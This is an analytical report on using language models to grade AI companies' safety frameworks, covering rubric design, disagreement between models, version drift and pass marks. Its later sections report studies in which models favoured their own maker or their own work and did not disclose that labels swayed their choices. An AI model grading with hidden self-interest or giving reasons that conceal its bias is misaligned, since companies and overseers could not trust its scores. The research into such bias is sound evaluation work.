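RAND's headline result is that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. This is little evidence about the method, because the baselines were weaker models that also used a single rubric. Comparing methods on the same model is more informative. Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with small groups of non-experts. GPT-4.1 was about 3 points closer to the experts than these groups were on the essays and about as close on the biology answers, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

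These tests give good reason to doubt that a more elaborate grader is more accurate, although they used models that are now old and material unlike a safety framework, and each grader was given a single text and didn't have to search for anything. Even if separate scores are needed so that companies can dispute them one by one, a single prompt could include the whole rubric and ask for a quotation and a score on every criterion.

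### Getting a score

Most graders have the model write a number or a label, so a model that assigns similar probabilities to a 3 and a 4 still outputs only one of them. Some graders instead average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model gives a 2 a probability of 10%, a 3 a probability of 60% and a 4 a probability of 30%, the score is 0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2. This allows finer distinctions between documents, but it only works if the model's developer lets users see the probabilities.

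A grader can also show the model two documents and ask which is better. Comparing every pair among twelve frameworks takes 66 comparisons, or 4,290 if each pair is compared separately on each of SaferAI's 65 criteria. This produces a ranking, which doesn't show whether the best framework is good. A company's rank also depends on which other companies are in the group, as with ESG ratings based on peer groups.

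Xu and colleagues replaced the number with five yes-or-no questions, each harder to satisfy than the last. They range from whether the document mentions the aspect to whether it offers something a reader can check, such as a link or a figure. The score is the number of yeses before the first no. The model has to support every yes with a quotation, and software confirmed that all 2,589 quotations appear in the documents. Further automatic checks changed only 6 of 1,447 scores, and the grader agreed with human annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. However, a real quotation can still be about the wrong model, as with StarCoder2-15B.

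The Atlas instead takes a majority vote among three models, so two can outvote a mistake by the third. But all three read the same search results, so voting can't make up for a bad search. Mamirov and colleagues don't explain what happens when the models choose three different labels.

### Adding up the scores

The final grade is usually a weighted sum of the scores, as with ESG ratings. The Atlas first has to turn its labels into numbers, and its paper and website conflict on how it does this. In the paper, superficial statements score lower than detailed ones, though it gives no value for "Mentioned". On the website, AI Transparency Atlas, a subsection earns full points if the information is present and none otherwise.

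A developer that wrote one vague sentence on each of the 36 topics would score 100 under the website's rule, but 50 if "Mentioned" earned half points. The paper's results fit the website's rule. Across all the models, developers lost 148 points for missing information on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each topic is worth four points, and all three totals are multiples of four, as they would be if every model got either four points or none.

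Mamirov and colleagues gave safety topics the most weight so that gaps there would show up in the total. This works when a developer's scores vary across sections. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max would score 70 if all eight sections counted equally, but it scores 61 with the Atlas's weights because it gets only 16% on safety evaluation. xAI's Grok 3 scores 75.5 with or without the weights.

### Why the Atlas and the Transparency Index disagree about xAI

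Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the leaders, with about 80%, while human graders gave it 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index. Some of the gap comes from grading different models, since the 14 is for Grok 3 and the Atlas also covers newer ones. But Grok 3 alone scores 75.5 on the website, which is still 61.5 points above the human graders' score.

The next table sets Grok 3's points in the Atlas beside the closest results in the Transparency Index:

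| Atlas section | Points for Grok 3 | Closest results from Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | 13.5 of 15 | 0% on model information |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 of 6 | no separate score |
| Training data | 9 of 15 | 0% on data acquisition and data properties |
| Hardware, software and energy | 2 of 5 | 11% on computing power |
| Intended use | 5 of 10 | 60% on acceptable use |
| Critical risks | 20 of 20 | 0% on risks |
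| Safety evaluation | 16 of 25 | 0% on risks |
| Risk mitigation | 4 of 4 | 0% on mitigations in the model, 40% on mitigations for its use |
| **Total** | **75.5 of 100** | **14 of 100** |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, some section scores also show which subsections earned points. Grok 3 lost only 1.5 points on model details, so it must have received the 4 points for describing its architecture. A score of 9 on training data requires the 7 points for the training dataset and 2 for a smaller item.

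Grok 3 therefore earned 47 points on topics for which the human graders gave xAI nothing: 4 for architecture, 7 for the training dataset, 20 for critical risks and 16 for safety evaluation. Without them it would have scored 28.5, mostly for basics such as its version, inputs and intended uses. That is still 14.5 points more than it got in the Transparency Index. So roughly 14.5 points of the 61.5-point gap between the two scores come from differences in topics and weights, and the other 47 come from topics that both gradings covered but scored differently.

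Lenient scoring and bad retrieval could explain roughly those 47 points at most, and they probably explain fewer because the Transparency Index has stricter criteria than the Atlas on the same topics. To earn the Index's point for evaluating risks, a company must test its model before release and publish the results at release. The Atlas requires only that there be information on, say, cyber risk.

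The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the center that publishes the index, includes the human graders' reasons for each score and has a good example of that strictness. The graders found a statement that xAI had trained Grok 3 on its Colossus computing cluster, and a page listing the cluster's size as 200,000 chips. They still withheld the point for hardware because xAI hadn't said whether it used all of the chips for Grok 3. A reasonable person could give the point under the Atlas's looser criterion.

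The 7 points for the training dataset are harder to justify. The Transparency Index starts with an easy question about the broad methods a company uses to get its data, such as crawling the web or buying licenses. The graders found no answer from xAI. The closest thing was a privacy policy that lets xAI use people's conversations to improve its service. They gave it no points, though a lenient model might have counted it.

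The Atlas may also have found documents that the human graders could not have seen. Wan and colleagues gathered their evidence in May and June 2025, but Mamirov and colleagues cite xAI's November 2025 card for Grok 4.1, which does discuss training data. If a search for Grok 3 returned that card, the three models may have credited Grok 3 with information about its successor.

It makes little difference that xAI didn't submit its own report to the Transparency Index, because the Index and the Atlas both used only public information about the company. Companies that did submit a report scored about twice as high on the Index, mainly because they disclosed new information.

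Two other models on the website also appear in the Transparency Index. Meta's Llama 4 scores 77.5 in the Atlas and 31 in the index, and Google's Gemini 2.5 scores 68 and 41. Gemini ranks first of the three in the index but last in the Atlas, behind Llama 4 and Grok 3. A lower bar would explain why all three score higher in the Atlas, but it wouldn't change their order if it raised every score equally. Different topics could have changed the order, as could searches that work better for some companies than for others.

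The published scores aren't enough to determine how much of the 47 points comes from looser criteria, lenient reading or the wrong documents. To find out, someone would have to check that the passages behind each of Grok 3's labels are about Grok 3, then have people grade them with the Atlas's own rubric.

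## How much the grade depends on which model gives it

The Atlas and the Transparency Index used different rubrics, documents and graders, so their scores for Grok 3 can't show how much a grade depends on which model gives it. Measuring that requires giving several models the same text and instructions. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) did this in *Same Text, Different Numbers* with earnings calls, in which a company's managers present their results and take questions from analysts.

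### Seven models read the same transcripts

The texts came from 1,946 calls that 501 large American companies held in 2024. Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the managers' answers, about 3,900 words per call, and gave them to one model from each of seven developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They chose cheap models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, because researchers scoring thousands of documents usually do. All seven are now well behind the best models.

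Every model got the same prompts. Each prompt defined one quality, such as how clear and direct the managers' answers are, described the two ends of a numerical scale, and restricted the model to the text. The model returned a score, its confidence in the score, and a sentence or two of justification. The thirteen measures included sentiment, uncertainty, climate risk, political risk and several aspects of corporate culture.

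The rank correlation between two models averaged 0.52, about as low as the 0.54 correlation between ESG rating agencies. The agencies' disagreement is easier to explain because they collect different data. Agreement between the models varied widely by measure. They mostly agreed on which managers sounded positive (0.85) but agreed little on which ones stressed integrity (0.32).

The models also differed in how high they scored. For a typical measure, the seven scores for a single call were spread three quarters as widely as all the scores for all the calls. On political risk, Claude and Qwen, Alibaba's model, scored more than 99% of calls at zero, while the other five scored 12% to 42% of them above zero. Boustanifar and Mansouri excluded Claude and Qwen from their analysis of political risk, so the agreement they report on it (0.52) leaves out the largest disagreement.

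### Where the variation comes from

A text can get a high score because it deserves one, because the model grades all texts leniently, or because the model grades this particular text leniently. Suppose the average score across all models and texts is 50. If this text averages 10 points above that across models, and this model averages 15 points above it across texts, the expected score is 75. If the model gives the text 80, the extra 5 points come from how this model grades this particular text.

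Because every model scored every call, Boustanifar and Mansouri could estimate how much of the total variance each part accounts for. On average, differences between the texts account for 34.4%, differences in the models' general levels for 33.4%, and the models' reactions to particular texts for 32.2%. So only about a third of the variation in a typical score reflects something about the call that the models agree on. Here are the shares for seven of the thirteen measures:

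| Measure | Average rank correlation | Text | Model's general level | Model's reaction to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% | 10% | 16% |
| Innovation | 0.76 | 52% | 25% | 23% |
| Uncertainty | 0.64 | 21% | 62% | 17% |
| Climate risk | 0.58 | 59% | 10% | 31% |
| Management clarity | 0.53 | 26% | 29% | 45% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% | 59% | 28% |
| Specificity, by counting | 0.23 | 4% | 68% | 28% |
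| **Average of all thirteen** | **0.52** | **34%** | **33%** | **32%** |

Differences in how high the models score overall cause different problems from differences in how they react to the text. On uncertainty, the models put the calls in a fairly similar order but disagreed widely about how uncertain the managers were, so their scores could still be used for a ranking. On management clarity, most of the disagreement was about which managers were clear, and adjusting for generous or harsh models can't fix that. Clarity is also the measure closest to what a grader looks for in a safety framework, since the prompt rewarded concrete answers and penalized vague or evasive ones.

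The third component includes noise, because each model scored each call only once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separated noise from the models' stable reactions by having twelve models grade 977 Brazilian student essays three times each. Differences between repeated gradings made up 7.8% of the variance, and the models' stable reactions to particular essays and essay topics made up 15.3%. With only one grading per essay, about a third of what looked like a model's opinion of an essay would therefore have been noise. Much of that noise came from a setting that made the models' answers more random. The text accounted for about 60% of the variance, a larger share than in the earnings calls.

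### Why an explicit counting rule failed

Stricter instructions lowered agreement between models when Boustanifar and Mansouri tested them on specificity. One prompt asked in general terms how specific the answers were. Another told the models to count every name of a person, place or organization and every percentage, sum of money, date and length of time, then divide the count by the number of words in the text. Although the counting rule leaves little to interpret, the average rank correlation fell from 0.54 under the general prompt to 0.23, the lowest of all the measures.

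The models went wrong in both halves of the calculation. The number of specific items they counted in a typical call ranged from 12 for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, though the counts were moderately correlated across calls (0.43). Their word counts were much worse. DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models reported totals of about a tenth of the true length, and OpenAI's reported more than twice the true length. According to its own output, DeepSeek's model estimated the number of words by dividing the number of characters by 4.5. When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced the models' word counts with the true ones, the correlation between the models' resulting scores doubled to 0.47.

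This is a reason to let software do the arithmetic, as the graders in the previous section do when they add up labels or count yeses. It is weaker evidence against detailed rubrics, because criteria such as "names the person who can halt deployment" require a model to find and interpret a passage, which models do far better than counting words. Still, the item counts differed by a factor of eight under a rule that listed exactly what to count, so precise wording doesn't guarantee that models will apply a criterion the same way.

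### The same passage, opposite scores

On a call in November 2024, managers at the electronics retailer Best Buy discussed how import tariffs could affect the company. OpenAI's model gave the call 0.75 out of 1 for political risk and quoted the remarks about tariffs. Qwen gave it 0.00, though its justification also mentioned the tariff discussion. The other models' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.70.

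Qwen's score of zero looks more like a failure to follow instructions than evidence for Boustanifar and Mansouri's conclusion that the two models interpret political risk differently. Their prompt lists tariffs as an example of political risk and reserves a score of exactly zero for texts that mention no political risk. A company that disputes a grade should first check whether the model misapplied the instructions, because a better model can fix that but not a real disagreement about what the criterion means.

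The justifications were useful in this case because they showed that both models had seen the passage. They are less useful as a sign of agreement, because the models' stated reasons overlapped only moderately even on sentiment, where their scores were very similar.

Boustanifar and Mansouri found that disagreement among the models was not related to the spread or accuracy of analysts' later forecasts, or to trading volume, price swings or the gap between buying and selling prices after the call. If models disagreed mainly about texts that are ambiguous to everyone, analysts and investors should also disagree more after those calls. This is weak evidence, because investors disagree about many things besides how a manager talks, but it doesn't support the idea that model disagreement measures the ambiguity of a disclosure.

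Models disagreed somewhat more about calls with a lot of forward-looking language. This could matter for safety frameworks, which contain if-then rules. The characteristics of the company and the text, together with the measure being scored, explained only about 20% of the disagreement.

### Whether a model's confidence helps

In the earnings calls, the models' stated confidence was nearly useless for deciding which scores to keep and which to send to people. About 30% of all scores had a stated confidence of exactly 0.80, and more than four fifths had one between 0.70 and 0.95.

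When Boustanifar and Mansouri kept only the calls on which both models in a pair were at least as confident as usual, the average correlation between the two models' scores fell from 0.52 to 0.48. With stricter cutoffs it fell as low as 0.33. Models were most confident about climate and political risk when they gave a zero, so keeping only confident scores leaves less variation to correlate, which probably explains part of the drop. But a more direct check also found almost no relationship between a model's confidence and how far its score was from the average of all seven models (a correlation of -0.08).

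Confidence was more useful in *TRAE* (Lee and Kim, 2026), a study of ESG documents. Three models classified 6,000 expert-labeled Korean sentences, first as related to ESG or not, and then as environmental, social or governance. Each model alone was right about 80% of the time and tended to be overconfident. When all three agreed on a label, they were right 87% of the time, and when all three also had a confidence of at least 0.90, they were right 95%.

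The two findings are compatible. Lee and Kim's models chose between a few labels for one sentence, and their confidence became informative only after the models had agreed. At the step that decides whether a sentence concerns ESG, the strictest filter covered only 33% of the sentences, presumably the easy ones, and left the rest to people. For a grader of safety frameworks, disagreement between models is a better signal than confidence that a person should check a score. Confidence can at most help filter the scores on which the models agree.

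### Newer models agree more, but not on everything

Boustanifar and Mansouri repeated part of their experiment on 250 of the calls with two models from September 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rank correlation between the OpenAI and Google models' scores barely changed for sentiment (from 0.91 to 0.92) and rose a little for management clarity (from 0.68 to 0.73). It rose most for the counting rule (from 0.37 to 0.61), because the newer models counted items and words much better.

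So newer models helped most where the older ones had been making plain mistakes. The gain was small for clarity, which takes more interpretation to judge. The comparison covers only two developers, whose older models already agreed more than most pairs did, and it looks at rankings rather than how high or low the grades were overall.

*Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (Kokubu, 2026) also looked at levels, using documents closer to AI companies' disclosures. Four leading models from spring 2026 (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro) read passages from ten Japanese companies' climate and sustainability reports. They scored each company from 1 to 5 on its emission targets, its tracking of progress and its alignment with outside standards.

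| Criterion | Rank correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Emission targets | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Tracking of progress | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Alignment with outside standards | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| **Average** | **0.71** | **0.44** |

The models ranked the companies similarly but agreed much less on the scores. DeepSeek's model, for instance, gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the others did. The models agreed most on scores for alignment with outside standards, where a model mostly has to check whether a report refers to a known framework.

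The models disagreed less than the low kappas suggest. GPT-5.5 gave the same score as another model in 64% of comparisons and differed by two points in only 2%. But the average score was 4.35 out of 5, so much of that agreement could be chance, which kappa discounts. When nearly every company does well on a rubric, it is hard to show that any grader can tell them apart. The figures are also rough because they come from ten companies and one run per model.

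Paying for more reasoning didn't seem to help. GPT-5.5, the only model run with extended reasoning, cost 85 cents per company, while the other three cost 15 cents combined. Its scores differed from the other models' scores no more than those models' scores differed from each other. Kokubu didn't run GPT-5.5 without reasoning, so the comparison also reflects other differences between the models.

### What averaging several models buys

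At these prices, a grader can afford to use several models and average their scores. The variance shares make it possible to work out how much this helps. Let T be the share of variance that comes from the text, L the share from the models' general levels and R the share from their reactions to particular texts. For the average of k models:

- Reliability of rankings = T / (T + R/k)
- Reliability of levels = T / (T + (L + R)/k)

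Both run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the averaged score would be the same with any other set of k models. The first formula leaves out L because a generous model raises every company's score by the same amount, which doesn't change their ranking as long as the same models grade every company. The second formula includes L because a different set of models would give higher or lower scores overall.

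With the average shares from the earnings calls, the formulas become 34.4/(34.4 + 32.2/k) for rankings and 34.4/(34.4 + 65.6/k) for levels:

| Number of models | Reliability of rankings | Reliability of levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Boustanifar and Mansouri use 0.80 as a demanding standard. In this example, a ranking needs four models to reach it and a level needs eight. Going from one model to three improves the ranking more than going from three to eight.

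The example uses average shares, but few real measures are close to the average. Boustanifar and Mansouri calculated reliability separately for each measure. When they averaged all the models, ten of the thirteen measures reached 0.80 for rankings, but only five did for levels. Sentiment needs one model for a reliable ranking and two for a reliable level. Management clarity would need eight and twelve, and integrity would need nine and 28. It would be hard to find 28 models from independent developers. A rubric for AI companies is likely to contain criteria of all these kinds, so a grader should calculate reliability for each criterion before deciding how many models to use.

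As with the ESG agencies, averaging doesn't remove errors that the graders share. The formulas count a shared bias as agreement, and it can't be detected from the models' scores alone. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about its own panel of nine models. In the earnings calls, the models agreed almost perfectly on sentiment, yet their average had a correlation of only 0.29 with a standard measure that counts positive and negative words. The word count is also an imperfect measure of sentiment, but the gap shows that agreement among models doesn't establish what they are measuring.

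### Reruns, new versions and other vendors

Two grades from language models can differ because they come from separate runs of the same model, different versions of it, or models from different vendors. Henseke and colleagues measured these three sources of variation separately. They had language models rate how much generative AI could help with 44 kinds of work task in each of 25 groups of occupations, a total of 1,100 combinations. The models rated job tasks rather than disclosures, but few studies separate the sources of variation so clearly.

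| What changed between ratings | Reliability of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing, Gemini 1.5 Pro run again | 0.962 |
| Nothing, GPT-4o run again | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.845 |
| Version, among OpenAI's models | 0.841 |
| Version, among Google's models | 0.745 |
| Vendor | 0.756 |

The figures measure how consistently the ratings rank the 1,100 combinations and ignore whether some ratings are higher overall. Each row uses different models, so small gaps between rows mean little. In general, rerunning a model changes the ranking slightly, while replacing it with another version can change the ranking as much as switching to another company's model. A panel with one model from each company therefore doesn't show how much the grades would change when those companies release new versions.

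**Reruns.** Rerunning the same model can change many individual verdicts while barely changing the overall score. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two chatbots' answers to 500 questions, then ran the same version again with its randomness setting at zero. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the verdict (a win, a loss or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the questions. Most of the changes canceled out, with 56 verdicts moving toward one chatbot and 49 toward the other between the first two runs.

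The unstable verdicts were mostly the close ones. When GPT-4.1 had rated the answers equal, 43% of verdicts changed on a rerun, compared with about 5% when it had a strong preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had one language model make 82 rubric judgments twice, and 71 of the verdicts stayed the same. It also tested Jev, a specialized model that gives the probability that an answer meets a criterion, and Jev's verdicts changed only where this probability was close to 50%.

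A total built from many criteria is therefore more trustworthy than the individual criterion scores. Suppose a rerun moved 13 of SaferAI's 65 criteria by 25 percentage points each, with ups and downs equally likely and all the criteria weighted equally. The company's total would typically change by about 1.4 points, which is enough to swap companies with close scores, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, but not to reshuffle the whole ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, reran its grader ten times and found that the noise was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models but about as large as a typical gap between neighbors in the ranking.

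A company that disputes its score on one criterion has a stronger case, since a rerun might well produce a different score. A grader can easily address this by running each criterion several times and publishing the spread. But a setup that gives more consistent verdicts isn't necessarily better. When Yorke made a few changes to the prompt, including telling GPT-4.1 to give its verdict without any reasoning, only 5.6% of verdicts changed on a rerun, but the model also called 43.5% of the comparisons a tie, up from 18.5%.

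New versions are harder to deal with because they can move every score in the same direction. Sunkavalli compared five older models with their successors on the Brazilian essays, which are graded out of 1,000. Scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. They fell by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, rose by 125 between two Amazon models, and fell by 71 between two Meta models. Even updates from the same developer moved scores in both directions, so one shift could not have been used to predict the next.

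A grader that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two annual reports would have reported a steep drop in scores for essays that hadn't changed. With AI companies' disclosures, the same mistake could make the industry seem to be getting more careful or more careless when only the grading model had changed. A grader can avoid this by keeping last year's documents and having the new model grade them too. Twenty essays graded by both versions were usually enough to detect four of the five shifts, but the 19-point shift took about a hundred. At most a few dozen companies publish safety frameworks, so a small shift could go unnoticed.

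A grader can keep using an old model version only while it remains available. Sunkavalli lost access to Anthropic's Sonnet 4 after the model had graded the Brazilian essays but before it could grade a second set in English. A public grader could likewise become unable to reproduce a score that a company has challenged, which is a good reason to save every answer the model gives.

Yorke also compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 500 questions. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.44 to 0.55 between models from different vendors, compared with 0.76 between reruns of GPT-4.1. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini changed the overall score by 0.2 points but changed 38% of the verdicts, so comparing only overall scores would miss this disagreement.

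However, the vendor explained only 11% of the disagreement among the nine models Henseke and colleagues used. The version explained 17%, and the other 72% was specific to one model's rating of one task in one occupation. This favors averaging ratings across models, since such idiosyncratic differences cancel out.

### Letter grades and pass marks need stable levels

A ranking needs only the order of the scores to be stable, but a letter grade or a pass/fail result depends on fixed cutoffs, so it also varies with how high the model tends to score.

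SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere 8%. If a regulator set the pass mark at 20%, five of the seven companies would pass. A model that ranked the companies identically but scored each one 5 points lower would pass only Anthropic and OpenAI. One that scored them 5 points higher would pass everyone except Cohere. A 5-point shift is well within the range that Sunkavalli found between versions, which was 2 to 13 points out of 100.

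Models that rank items similarly can still disagree widely about how many score above a cutoff. Henseke and colleagues calculated what share of British jobs scored above 0.5 for exposure to AI. The share ranged from under 0.1% to 38% depending on which model did the scoring, although the correlation between any two models' rankings was at least 0.74. Changing the rubric had a similar effect. When it required AI to save half the time on a task instead of a quarter, the share of jobs above the cutoff fell from 29% to 4%, but the order of the jobs hardly changed.

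*Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts* (Zietsman, 2026) found that scores depended on the model, though it studied documents about AI governance rather than company disclosures. Three models graded 34 files of instructions that software projects write for AI coding agents. Each file could earn up to 5 points for things such as defining success and setting limits on what the agent may do. Claude gave 50% of the files a failing score, below 2.5 points, compared with 47% for OpenAI's model and 15% for Gemini. All three found the same main weakness, that few files explain how the agent should treat different types of data, so a reader would have learned much the same from any of them about what to improve.

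Comparing a model's scores with human ones can correct much of its overall harshness or generosity, but the two can still disagree about which essays pass. Sunkavalli had an Amazon model grade the Brazilian essays and set the pass mark at 600 points. At first, 56% of all the essays had passing human scores but failed under the model. After an adjustment based on 100 human-graded essays, that share fell to 10%, but the model now passed another 16% that had failing human scores. Adding or subtracting a constant changes how generous the model is overall, but not how it scores one essay relative to another.

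Letter grades have several such cutoffs, so more companies will be close to one, but crossing it matters less. A company that slips from a B- to a C+ has lost little, whereas one that slips below a legal pass mark could face an investigation. Grading on a curve, with an A for the top quarter, would remove the effect of a model that grades everyone too high, but it has the same drawback as ESG ratings based on peer groups. If a regulator does need a pass mark, it should fix the panel of models and their versions in advance and have people decide the cases near the cutoff. Rerunning the models will help identify cases where noise could change the result, but it won't show whether the whole panel grades too high, because every rerun will have the same bias.

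## Whether the company's name or the model's maker sways the grade

A company's reputation could bias a whole panel of models at once. Their training data includes a lot of text about well-known companies, which could affect a company's score on every criterion. A model might also favor its own maker, or text written by a model like itself. That would be a conflict of interest for the leading models, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish safety frameworks that outsiders might ask Claude, GPT or Gemini to grade.

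No published study seems to have tested model graders on their own maker's safety documents. The evidence comes instead from student essays, financial texts, code, medical advice and questions about AI companies.

### Severity and halo

Sunkavalli's preregistered study of student essays also measured two habits that psychologists look for in human graders. Severity is how far a grader's average score is from a reference. Halo is the influence of a grader's overall impression on scores for separate criteria, similar to the rater effect among ESG agencies.

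On the Brazilian essays, the twelve models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it, out of 1,000. Yet all twelve had similar correlations with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56). On four sets of English essays, the averages of two trained people differed by about 1% of the scale, while the averages of eleven models spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven models would tend to span a wider range than two people, but on a fairer measure the models' averages still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

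On two of the four English sets, the models were harsher on the better essays. The same pattern in grading disclosures would shrink the best companies' lead in a ranking. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the models were harsher on the weaker essays.

To measure the halo effect, Sunkavalli predicted each essay's score on each of five skills from the essay's overall quality, the model's severity and the skill's difficulty. If a model scores an essay higher than predicted on one skill and also on the others, its overall judgment of the essay probably affected the individual scores. The differences between actual and predicted scores had an average correlation of 0.26 between skills, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across models.

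Trained people had correlations of 0.00 to 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another, so the models at first seemed to have at least as much halo. But the people had graded different essays with different rubrics. When the models graded the same English essays on the same traits, the result reversed:

| Essays | Models (median) | Two trained people |
|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
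| English set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human graders' figures rose because the calculation depends on which other graders it includes. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved, so there is no good evidence that models show a stronger or weaker halo effect than trained people.

The models had no information about the students, so this halo effect came from the essays themselves. A polished safety framework could benefit in the same way, whoever published it. Measuring how reputation affects grades requires experiments that change the name.

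### Hiding the company's name

Nakagawa, Hirano and Fujimoto (2024), in *Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models*, had models rate about 10,000 passages from Japanese companies' financial results from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). One prompt named the company and the other didn't. Adding the name had these effects:

| Model | Score rose | No change | Score fell |
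|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13% | 82% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | 67% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 84% | 9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7% | 88% | 4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 87% | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3% | 81% | 16% |

Nearly all the changes were by one point. A seventh model gave too few usable answers to compare.

Some of these changes could be noise, because Nakagawa and colleagues report no reruns of the same prompt. The passages themselves could also identify the company, as their example from Nissan does. And a model that scores most companies higher when it sees a name may be reacting to the different wording. Bias toward particular companies would raise some scores more than others, and the models differed in which companies gained. With GPT-3.5, the companies whose scores rose were smaller on average than those whose scores fell, while with Claude 3 Haiku they were larger.

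An older experiment found that names can make a model's judgment worse. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge whether more than 300,000 headlines were good or bad news for a company's stock, then simulated trading on its answers. They repeated the test with company and product names replaced by a nonsense word. For headlines from the model's training period, the trades surprisingly earned more without the names, especially for large companies, even though the names could have helped the model remember what happened next. For later headlines, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

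Prestige can also affect how models judge a document. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) found that language models reviewing scientific papers were strongly biased against authors from lower-ranked institutions, although they favored such authors in a few scenarios.

### Favoring the maker

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether a model's maker sways the grade. In one test, a user who is thinking of investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a competitor. GPT showed no such bias, and Gemini was slightly biased against Google.

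Another test shows how bias could enter a grade. A user with an interesting job gets a better-paid but duller offer and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. In 50% of answers where the offer came from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs, compared with 15% where the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favorable to leaving when the offer came from Anthropic (60 out of 100, compared with 53). A biased grader could likewise quote the better passages from its maker's framework and read them more generously.

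Betley and colleagues also tested grading directly by giving coding agents sets of four answers and asking them to pick the best. The same model had written all four answers, but each was randomly labeled as the work of a different model. An unbiased agent would pick each label 25% of the time. On math proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked the answer labeled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labeled GPT-4o 26% of the time. OpenAI's Codex preferred the GPT-4o label to the Claude 3 Opus label on general questions but not on proofs.

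Both agents also preferred labels of more capable models, so part of the effect could come from beliefs about quality. But the agents' own ratings of the models' abilities didn't match their choices between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o. Neither agent told the user that the labels had influenced its choices in any of the 500 runs the researchers checked for each, so a company that suspects bias can't rely on the grader's written reasons to reveal it.

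The results don't establish that Claude is more biased than its competitors, because the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models.

### Favoring its own writing

A model could also favor its maker's framework because a similar model helped write it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models grade their own and each other's work against yes-or-no criteria. They compared how often each model wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

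On programming problems, where software could check the answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to pass its own wrong answers, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it sounds because 97% of its verdicts were right. On a test of following simple instructions, most models' ratios were only slightly above 1. On medical advice, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of models did, after allowing for its general leniency. Llama models showed no such preference there.

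Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without knowing who had made them. Seven models gave their own selections higher scores on average, but most graders also rated some models' selections higher than others. The average preference for their own selections disappeared after the researchers adjusted for these differences and for how harshly each model graded, and excluded two models that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighboring scores.

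The models' preference for their own work returned when the selections were labeled. Labeling a selection "your own" rather than the work of "another language model" raised its score by 0.43 points, regardless of its actual source. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the scores of selections labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered the scores of those labeled as another model's. With research proposals, the "your own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a scale of 1 to 10 but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1.

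These shifts are about 7% and 2% of their scales. If a maker's name shifted a safety framework's grade by similar proportions, the grade would move by 2 to 7 points out of 100, more than the one point between Anthropic and OpenAI in SaferAI's ranking. The real effect could be smaller, because labeling work with the name of a model's maker is different from labeling it as the model's own.

### A test that would settle it

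Someone could test this by having models from several makers grade the same framework with its names intact, removed and swapped for another company's. Here are invented scores for an Anthropic framework:

| Grader | Names intact (Anthropic) | Names removed | Names swapped (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 40 | 37 | 36 |
| GPT | 37 | 37 | 39 |
| Gemini | 38 | 37 | 37 |

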